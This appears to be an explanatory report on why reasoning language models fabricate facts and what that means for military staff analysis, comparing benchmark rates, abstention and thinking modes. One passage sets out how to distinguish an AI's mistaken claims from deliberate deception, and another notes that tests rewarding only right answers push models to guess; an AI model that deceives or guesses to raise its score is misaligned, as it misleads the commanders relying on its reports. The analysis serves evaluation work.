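# Reasoning models and fabrication in military analysis

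## Reasoning models, fabrication and the analytic work of a military staff

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Developers train such models for problems that take many steps, and Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe exceptional performance in mathematics, coding and logic. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, surpassed the company's earlier reasoning model o1 in various fields. But on PersonQA, an in-house test built from publicly available facts about people, o3 invented answers about twice as often as o1, according to figures that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The trade press soon covered the result, in articles such as BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why*. In the *o3 and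 o4 mini system card*, published with the release, OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims as well as more false ones. Both o1 and o3 reason before they answer, so this is not a comparison between a model that reasons and one that does not.

The puzzle matters to a military staff, the group that collects information and writes plans and assessments for a commander. Staff papers contain long chains of inference that start from specific facts about named people, units and places, and o3's results on inference and on specific facts were very different.

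### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers first create a base model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text. Most of what the finished model can recall about the world, including details about foreign colonels, comes from this stage. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers supply problems with written-out solutions and adjust the model's parameters until it produces similar text.

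The next stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour. The model attempts a problem many times. A program checks each final answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the key or running tests on a piece of code, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that passed more probable in future. Some developers also reward individual steps, but the reward usually depends on a checkable final answer. Mathematics and code supply many such answers, but there is no answer key for a judgement about how a general behaves under pressure.

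DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the standard example. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. Fine-tuning the model first fixed these problems, and according to Hu and colleagues, this combination is now the dominant method.

There is less agreement about what the reinforcement learning adds. Some studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues compare models by whether at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. In these experiments the base models caught up with the reasoning models when *k* was large, which suggests that the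 training mostly made existing abilities reliable on the first try. Other researchers found that models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model never produced. These findings could both be right if reinforcement learning extends a model's range only where fine-tuning has already taught the component skills. Both accounts concern how a model uses skills, and neither gives a reason to expect that the training adds facts about people.

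### What happens at the user's end

Before answering, the model generates a reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate steps. In a typical trace, the model divides a problem into smaller ones, works backwards from a goal, checks a result, or abandons a path and returns to an earlier point. The checking can look more thorough than it is. One study in Hu and colleagues' survey found that reflection during a run mostly confirms the answer already reached and rarely changes it. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, some models also reason between visible passages of an answer and between calls to outside tools.

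Users can often control how much a model reasons. A thinking mode turns the reasoning steps on or off, and an effort setting makes them longer or shorter. OpenAI lists settings from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none", so a user can shorten their reasoning but cannot switch it off. Even at the same setting, the models use fewer tokens on tasks that look simple, so two questions asked at "high" may get very different amounts of reasoning.

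The vendor usually decides separately how much of the trace the user sees, and a product may show all of it, a summary or nothing. OpenAI does not show its models' raw reasoning but offers programmers a summary. Vercel, a software company whose gateway passes requests to many vendors' models, documents an option that leaves the reasoning out of the reply, though the model still reasons. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, that a summary cannot establish what happened in the steps it omits. Even a full trace is generated text and may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the answer.

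### Fabrication and its neighbours

Researchers mostly use the term hallucination, which Yu and colleagues define as generated content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the sources it is supposed to rest on. A hypothetical profile of a foreign brigade commander shows what counts as fabrication and what does not.

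Suppose an analyst gives a model a file on a Colonel Dosek. The file holds an official biography, which dates his commission to 1996 and his command of the brigade to 2023, and a newspaper interview. The analyst asks for a one-page profile drawn only from the file. The page that comes back contains these statements:

- Dosek wrote a staff-college thesis on river crossings in 2009.
- He took command after 17 years of service.
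- His headquarters is in Marnau (source: newspaper interview).

The thesis is a fabrication, since Dosek never wrote one and the file doesn't mention one. The figure of 17 years is a subtraction error. Both dates are in the biography, so anyone with the file can correct the figure to 27 in seconds.

A logical mistake works in much the same way. Suppose the biography states that all graduates of the war college speak English, and that Dosek speaks English. A model that concludes he is a graduate has drawn an invalid inference from sound premises. Yu and colleagues record unsupported premises and invalid inferences separately, because an unsupported premise needs evidence, while an invalid inference needs a corrected step. This distinction is harder to maintain in a finished document. If the profile calls Dosek a war-college graduate without showing the steps, the reader sees a specific false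 statement presented as fact. That is a fabrication by the definition above, even though a faulty inference produced it.

The Marnau sentence has a different problem. The headquarters is there, but Dosek did not mention it in the interview. Yu and colleagues separate factuality (is the claim correct?) from source faithfulness (does the supplied evidence support it?), and the Marnau sentence is factual but not faithful to its source. It meets the second half of the definition of fabrication only because the analyst required the profile to be based on the file. "Marnau" would be a correct answer to an open question about where the brigade has its headquarters. The sentence therefore needs a proper source, whereas the thesis has to be removed.

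An analyst can often test a claim about an obscure foreign officer only by checking whether a source supports it. Yu and colleagues note that failure to find a source in an open search does not establish that a claim is false; its truth remains unknown. An analyst who searches widely for Dosek's thesis and finds nothing has shown that the sentence about it lacks support, but the thesis may still exist in a foreign archive.

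Nothing on Dosek's page is evidence of deception. A charge of deception requires evidence of intent, which Yu and colleagues describe as goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. A false statement is not evidence of intent, however often the model repeats it. Yu and colleagues call for tests that change the incentives and tests of what information the system had. An investigator might run the task with and without an instruction that complete profiles score higher, and ask the model separately whether the file covers Dosek's education. If the thesis appeared only with that instruction, and the model correctly answered that the file has no entry on education, there would be some reason to suspect deception.

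The model could instead have written "Education: not in the file". This would have been an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Abstention has a use in staff work that it lacks in a quiz, because a commander who sees the gap can send someone to find the missing information.

### Four staff tasks

A model can produce a statement in a staff product (any written output of a staff) in three ways. It may recall the statement from training, read it in a supplied document or infer it from other statements. The mix of the three varies between staff tasks.

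A leadership profile describes a foreign commander's career, training, associates, decision-making habits and likely conduct under pressure. It is the task closest to PersonQA. A model has to recall the career facts or read them in a source, then infer the commander's character from them. There is little public information about mid-ranking officers, but the template for a profile usually has headings for all of these topics.

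An order of battle lists an opponent's units with their command structure, strength, equipment and location. Compiling one mostly means reading many reports that disagree and carry different dates. The model has to determine, for example, whether two reports describe one battalion that moved or two battalions, and if it makes up a unit number, that number looks exactly like a real one.

The enemy estimate builds on both. In it the staff sets out what the opponent can do and will probably do, which takes several steps of inference about terrain, supply, timing and intentions. Its conclusion is a forecast, which can turn out wrong even if nothing was fabricated. Fabrication occurs in the evidence given for the forecast, as when an estimate predicts a river crossing on the grounds that the brigade rehearsed one last spring, when no such exercise took place.

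To compare courses of action, the staff weighs its own side's options against criteria such as speed, risk and ease of supply, often in a table with weighted scores. The sums are easy to check, but the scores are harder because each depends on facts such as the load a bridge can bear or the fuel a battalion burns in a day, and a model that lacks such a figure may fabricate one.

Armed forces have tried language models on tasks like these. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, an overview from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, describes several examples. Two US officers used such models during exercises to search open sources on target countries and draft intelligence reports. The company Scale AI built Hermes, an experimental model for planning how to deter an adversary short of war, for the US Marine Corps School of Advanced Warfighting. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale AI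 a contract for Thunderforge, to support theatre-level planning. Chinese military researchers adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model to gather and process intelligence, and a team at a Chinese military university is reportedly developing a model to predict how human adversaries behave. These are mostly experiments and press reports, so they are better evidence of interest in the tasks than of routine use.

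### Which armed forces give staffs these models

The largest published user numbers come from the United States. GenAI.mil, the generative AI platform of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government so that users could get what Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls a "first, second and third opinion". ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staffs also receive reasoning capability, which the department advertises in Grok as "deep-thinking inference", with a choice of Auto, Fast and Expert modes. By 31 August, 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million people had used the platform, and in late September Graham (2026) reported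 a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026); one official suggested using them for jobs such as reconciling supply and maintenance updates. More sensitive analysis belongs on classified networks, and in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their models there. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as data synthesis, situational understanding and decision support. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product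 through AI at least once before bringing it in. Joint Base San Antonio noted at the launch of GenAI.mil that the platform reminds users to double-check everything it provides.

British plans cover two of the same fields of work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter of 10 June from the ministry's leaders to all personnel, announced a taskforce to bring AI into intelligence fusion and planning. Access to frontier models at every level of classification was still an aim. The minister Luke Pollard (2026) stated in *Ministry of Defence*, a written parliamentary answer, that officials may already use approved language models to help draft policy and legislation, and that they remain responsible for the result.

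France began opening its own platform to all defence personnel in December 2024. It offers chat, summaries and translation, and an officer quoted in the Ministère des Armées' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025) hopes to spend the time saved on the critical steps of the staff process. In January 2026 the ministry announced a three-year framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* links the agreement to staff work and operational decisions. Germany's defence ministry wants AI to improve staff and administrative work markedly, according to BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a policy in force since 9 April. The ministry also asks for appropriate transparency in AI models, above all where they support decisions.

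## Person-fact tests and the ways to count a fabrication

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, reported accuracy and a "hallucination rate" on PersonQA for both models and for o1. Accuracy was 0.47 for o1, 0.59 for o3 and 0.36 for o4-mini. The hallucination rate was 0.16 for o1, 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for o4-mini.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, but said the cause needed more research.

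Outsiders cannot check this account directly. OpenAI described PersonQA in a single line. The card omits sample questions, the number of questions, the prominence of the people, the instructions given to the models and the grading method. It also omits how many questions each model declined to answer, so outsiders cannot be certain whether o3 simply answered more often.

### Three rates from the same answers

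A reader can probably work out the missing number. Suppose a model gets *R* questions right and *W* wrong, and leaves *U* unanswered. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a measure of fabrication:

- Wrong-answer rate = *W* / (*R* + *W* + *U*)
- Attempt accuracy = *R* / (*R* + *W*)
- Guessing rate = *W* / (*W* + *U*)

A user can use the wrong-answer rate to estimate how many false statements to expect from a list of questions, and attempt accuracy to judge how far to trust an answer they already have. The guessing rate leaves out the questions the model got right and measures how often it answered the rest instead of declining.

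If OpenAI's two figures are both shares of all the questions, whatever is left over must be the unanswered share. For every 100 PersonQA questions, that gives:

| Model | Right | Wrong (wrong-answer rate, %) | Unanswered | Attempt accuracy | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 75% | 30% |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 64% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 43% | 75% |

o1 does best on all three measures, but the ranking of o3 and o4-mini depends on the measure. o4-mini gave more wrong answers per 100 questions than o3, and its answers were less likely to be right. However, o3 gave a wrong answer to 33 of the 41 questions it did not get right, a slightly higher proportion than o4-mini's 48 of 64.

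The unanswered column fits OpenAI's explanation. Unanswered questions fell from 37 with o1 to 8 with o3. The 29 extra answers added a net 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. o1 was right on three-quarters of the questions it answered, but only about four in ten of the extra answers were right. One would expect this if o3 had started answering the questions o1 was least likely to get right.

Whether that was a good trade depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a blank scores zero and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Then o1 scores 47 − 16*c* and o3 scores 59 − 33*c*, so o3 does better when *c* is below about 0.7 and o1 does better when it is above. A staff officer who has briefed a commander on a thesis that never existed would probably put *c* well above 1. If *c* is above about 3, both models score below zero, which is worse than leaving every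 question blank.

The first of two reasons to be careful with this arithmetic is that OpenAI's card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers". The two figures cannot both be shares of attempts, because they would then add up to about 1 for each model, and o1's add up to 0.63. But OpenAI could have counted accuracy per attempt and hallucinations per question. In that case, o1 attempted only about 30% of the questions, and o3 was more accurate than o1 on the questions it attempted. The guessing rates become 19% for o1, 63% for o3 and 66% for o4-mini, so o3 and o4-mini no longer reverse order. A later OpenAI article, discussed below, makes it more likely that both figures are shares of all questions.

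The other reason is sample size. If PersonQA had only 100 questions, the guessing rates of o3 and o4-mini would each be based on a few dozen questions, and chance could easily produce a five-point gap between them. The gap between o1 and o3 is far too large to be explained by chance in this way.

### Two reasoning models with the same knowledge

SimpleQA, the other test in the card, has about four thousand short factual questions on many subjects. OpenAI called the difference between o1 and o3 on it minor. o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. Subtracting these from 100% gives the share of questions left blank, which is 9% for o1 and none for o3.

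SimpleQA became more informative in September 2025, when OpenAI published the abstention rates of two small reasoning models in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The models are o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is from the next generation.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempt accuracy | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 33% |
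| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 99% |

The last two columns follow from the first three. The three published shares add up to 100%, and OpenAI equates the error rate with the hallucination rate, which supports reading the PersonQA figures as shares of all questions.

The accuracy of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differed by only two points. Even that difference may not be meaningful, because o4-mini scored 20% right and 79% wrong on the same test in the April card. But o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. By declining about half the questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini avoided 49 false statements per 100 questions and lost at most a couple of right answers.

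A model that reasons before it answers can therefore have a high or a low wrong-answer rate, depending largely on whether it guesses or abstains when it doesn't know. OpenAI blames the guessing partly on tests that count only right answers, where a guess may earn a point but a blank can't. The table doesn't show whether reasoning also affects the rate, because the two models come from different generations and surely differ in more than their readiness to abstain.

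In OpenAI's own example of fabrication, its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday and doctoral dissertation title of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the research. They got three different answers to each question, all wrong. The sentence about Colonel Dosek's staff-college thesis is the same kind of error, and an analyst might well catch it by asking the question three times.

### AA-Omniscience

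PersonQA and SimpleQA are OpenAI's tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, built a larger test to separate knowledge from guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, discarded or rewrote ambiguous ones, and tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard.

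The models receive no documents or search tools, so the test measures recall alone. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting a gap is better than giving a wrong answer. This encouragement to abstain matters for comparisons with PersonQA, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 received any.

Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in a particular unit, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted.

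Artificial Analysis reports accuracy as a share of all questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the guessing rate, with partially correct answers counted among the questions the model did not get right. OpenAI uses the same name for the wrong-answer rate. The same PersonQA answers from o3 therefore give a hallucination rate of 33% by OpenAI's definition and 80% by Artificial Analysis's.

A guessing rate in a headline is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not get right. In the first round of results, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%. The 81% applies to the 61 questions in every 100 that it did not get right, so GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100. It gave fewer than half as many correct answers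 as GPT-5 and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

Jackson and colleagues combine the two in a headline score, which is right answers minus wrong answers as a share of all questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, which is the case *c* = 1 in the calculation above. On PersonQA, o1 would score 31 by this method, o3 would score 26 and o4-mini −12. Only three of the first 36 models on AA-Omniscience scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

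For the same reason, a low guessing rate should be read alongside accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question, which makes it safe but of little use.

### The rates in autumn 2026

OpenAI's newest models improved sharply in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so it did not lower its guessing rate by giving fewer correct answers.

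Artificial Analysis then changed the test in version 1.1, from October 2026, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, corrected others, and now uses a different grading model. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Dropping easy questions lowers a model's accuracy but should hardly affect its guessing rate, since questions the model got right never counted towards that rate. The new questions and grading model could raise or lower the guessing rate.

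| Model | Effort setting | Test version | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | maximum | 1 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 1 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 1.1 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 1.1 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 1.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 1.1 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 1.1 | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the Claude figure from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the two Gemini figures from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect a change in the test rather than a relapse, because the two models were scored on different versions of it.

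Every model in the table reasons before it answers, but the rates within version 1.1 range from 4% to 59%. An analyst who knows only that a product contains a reasoning model can therefore say almost nothing about how often it will guess.

General ability does not predict guessing any better. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, which combines nine tests, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 in November, but their guessing rates were 11% and 50%. The models that generate the most text are not the ones that guess the most, either. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that at its launch Gemini 4 Argon equalled GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index while using 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. Those token counts cover many kinds of task, so they are only weak evidence about factual questions, but they are hard to reconcile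 with the idea that more reasoning always means more fabrication.

The published scores also let readers calculate how many answers were wrong. If *A* is the accuracy and *g* the guessing rate, the wrong-answer rate is *g*(1 − *A*), and the net score is *A* minus the wrong-answer rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, with about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, with about 65 right and 17 wrong. Claude therefore gives six or seven more right answers than Gemini per 100 questions, and about a dozen more wrong ones. The choice between o1 and o3 in 2025 involved much the same trade-off, but Claude and Gemini are both recent models near the top of the rankings.

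I think the natural reading is that the guessing rate is mostly something developers can set.

According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI nearly halved its rate from one model to the next while accuracy rose. In April 2026, a reasoning model, a version of Grok 4.20, already had the lowest rate on its leaderboard, at 17%. Comparing different models cannot settle whether each would guess less with its reasoning switched off, which requires testing the same model in both modes.

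The rates also apply to particular configurations. Artificial Analysis tested commercial models at a fixed effort setting, with a prompt that invites abstention. A staff officer who uses Grok on GenAI.mil in Auto mode, under whatever instructions the platform adds, may see a different rate. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis first reported on them.

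### Questions about foreign officers and units

PersonQA covers people, but its facts are public, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how famous the people are. AA-Omniscience has no military domain. All its questions are in English, and Jackson and colleagues note that many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. A foreign brigade commander's career, however, may appear only in a regional newspaper, in another script, under several spellings of the name.

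For obscure people, the guessing rate is a better figure to look up than the wrong-answer rate, because the fewer answers a model knows, the closer its wrong-answer rate gets to its guessing rate. Every AA-Omniscience question has a published answer, and the best models now know roughly two thirds of the answers. If models knew only 10% of the answers to a staff's questions about mid-ranking officers, and their guessing rates stayed the same, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 53 wrong answers per 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 about 45, Gemini 4 Carbon about 10 and Gemini 4 Argon about 4.

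This calculation is weakest in assuming that the guessing rate stays the same. OpenAI gives a reason it might fall. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate its confidence. By analogy, a model may be less likely to fabricate about a colonel absent from its training data than about a general who appears there in a few articles. However, many facts about officers are like birthdays in that no general pattern predicts them, and OpenAI names such rare, arbitrary facts as a source of hallucinations. Only a test on little-known officers could show which effect is stronger.

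Some of these grading rules suit military analysis better than others. Jackson and colleagues require an exact match for section numbers, version numbers and other numeric identifiers. Unit designations should be graded the same way, because the 24th Brigade and the 25th are different units. But their grading also counts a reply as not attempted if the model says it does not know and then offers two possible names. On a military staff, one of those names could easily end up in the next draft without the warning.

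The tests also differ from a profile in that they ask for one short answer at a time, which makes a blank easy to see and count. When a model writes a page about Colonel Dosek, it determines how many claims the page contains, and a reader does not notice missing facts unless the template has a heading for them. If o3 makes more claims overall, as OpenAI believes, a test with one answer per question measures only part of the effect.

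Postings cause a different problem because they change. AA-Omniscience adds dates and version numbers to its questions so that each has a single lasting answer. An early draft of one question asked which case had addressed a point of contract law, and the revision specifies the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set concerned facts that first became public in 2025. A staff, however, needs to know who commands the brigade now. If Dosek handed over his command in August and the model's training data end in the spring, the model will name Dosek. Every source in its training data agrees, so it isn't guessing, and a model that abstains whenever it is unsure would give the same wrong answer.

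## Whether the reasoning itself causes the difference

o3 was better than o1 at hard problems and invented more answers on PersonQA, so it is tempting to blame the reasoning. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The models differ in their reasoning.
2. They differ in how often they fabricate.
3. Nothing else that differs between them explains the difference in fabrication.

OpenAI's results support the first two. The third fails because o1 and o3 may differ in more than their reasoning. Between releases, a developer may change the training data, the rewards, the model's size and its readiness to decline a question. Any of these could change how often the model fabricates, as the gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests.

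"The reasoning" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the reasoning trace or the training that taught the model to generate one. Turning thinking mode off removes the trace but doesn't undo the training, so any tendency to guess that came from the training may remain.

### Released models compared in pairs

Comparing a reasoning model with a close relative that does not reason could tighten the third premise. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are such a pair, built from the same base model, but studies comparing them conflict. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) found more hallucination in R1 on three tests, while *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found R1 more accurate on two others. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested later versions of both models on obscure facts and found wrong-answer rates of 22% for V3 and 25% for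 R1, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. If the direction of the effect depends on the test, this pair cannot show that reasoning raises fabrication in general.

Yao and colleagues tested twelve pairs on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of 17,944 trivia questions. TriviaQA comes with Wikipedia excerpts, which they removed so that the models had to answer from memory. They grouped the pairs by whether training used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning or only one of these stages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

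| Recipe | Pair | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
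| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
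| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Every score rose for the models that went through both training stages. For the single-stage models, 12 of the 16 scores fell, and MiMo-7B lost two thirds of its accuracy on TriviaQA. All twelve reasoning models generate a reasoning trace. If the trace alone were enough to cause errors, the two-stage models should have got worse too, so the training recipe is a more likely cause.

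The training recipe may explain the difference, but the comparisons don't establish this, because the pairs also differ in their data, rewards and size. Yao and colleagues also compared the single-stage models with base models, but compared three of the four two-stage models with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. R1's gain, for example, is measured against V3 rather than the base model R1 came from, which was too expensive to run. They acknowledge that a stricter study would control the training data, the number of updates and the settings, and that it would need an extremely large amount of computing power.

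They also scored only accuracy and did not count abstentions, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more fabrication. Some of the failures were runaway repetition. When they asked DeepMath-Zero for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it repeated nearly the same invented sentence until it ran out of space, and never gave an answer. Such repetition appeared in 18% of its wrong outputs on SimpleQA, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. A staff officer would spot a page of repeated sentences at once, but could easily miss an invented staff-college thesis.

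Yao and colleagues also asked some models each question ten times to see whether the answers a model repeated most consistently were most likely to be right. The average gap between consistency and correctness was 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, slightly better than its base model's 0.146. For Qwen3-14B it was 0.183, worse than its base model's 0.110. An analyst who checks a claim by asking the model again will therefore learn less from some reasoning models than from their base models.

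They also report that single-stage training partly erases the signs of uncertainty inside a model, which they looked for with a trained detector. This result deserves less weight because nine of the detector's ten accuracy figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying error.

### One model with thinking on and off

The Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba allow a cleaner comparison, because the same parameters can run with or without a reasoning trace. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model goes straight to its answer. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA in both modes and sorted the questions by what happened when thinking was on.

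| Model size (billion parameters) | Wrong in both modes | Wrong became right | Right became wrong | Right in both modes | Net gain (points) | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 62.98% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 19.32% | 6.94 | 21.8% |
| 4 | 48.06% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 33.96% | 6.32 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 36.08% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 44.68% | 4.24 | 14.4% |
| 14 | 30.43% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 52.36% | 3.70 | 11.4% |
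| 32 | 28.60% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 54.92% | 3.95 | 10.2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. For Qwen3-32B, thinking repaired 10.22% of all answers and spoiled 6.27%, a net gain of 3.95 points. With thinking off, the model was right on 6.27 + 54.92 = 61.19% of the questions. Thinking spoiled 6.27/61.19, or about one in ten, of those right answers and repaired about a quarter of the wrong ones. The model's accuracies with thinking on and off are almost identical to those Yao and colleagues found for it.

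Thinking raised accuracy at every model size, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that reasoning traces cause fabrication in general. But on some questions, thinking led the model from a correct answer to a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

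Wang and colleagues call this "thinking-induced hallucination". The term probably covers too many cases, because models generate answers with some randomness, and running the same mode twice would also turn some right answers wrong. The table has no such rerun for comparison, and the evaluation used slightly different randomness settings for the two modes. The share of answers that thinking itself makes wrong is therefore probably below 6.27%, and the share it corrects below 10.22%. The estimate of the net gain is more reliable, because random changes in the two directions cancel out on average.

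These figures do not separate wrong answers from abstentions either. The *FlagEval Findings Report* separates them for DeepSeek-V3.1, another model with a thinking switch. The model declined no questions in either mode, and its wrong-answer rate was 32.1% with thinking off and 28.8% with thinking on. That agrees with the Qwen3 results, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 questions, which would make the gap little more than one question per run.

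Wang and colleagues then tried to keep the repairs and prevent the damage. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares each attempt at a question with the average of a group of attempts, all with thinking on. A poor attempt can look good if the rest of the group is worse. Their method, MARGO, uses groups of eight attempts, six with thinking and two without. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. If both attempts without thinking are right but only two of the six with thinking are, the average of the six is −1/3 and the average of all eight is 0. A wrong attempt with thinking is then one point below the average instead of two thirds of a point, so the training discourages it more.

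Across six factual tests, MARGO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B with thinking from 22.8% to 25.5%, and of Qwen3-8B from 27.6% to 29.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached only 23.3% and 27.9%. Average mathematics scores also rose, by 0.5 and 1.5 points, so improving factual accuracy did not weaken mathematical ability, at least in these small models. The gains are modest, and both models still failed on over 70% of the factual questions on average. Because the reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer, MARGO did not teach the models to decline to answer.

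### Questions with no right answer

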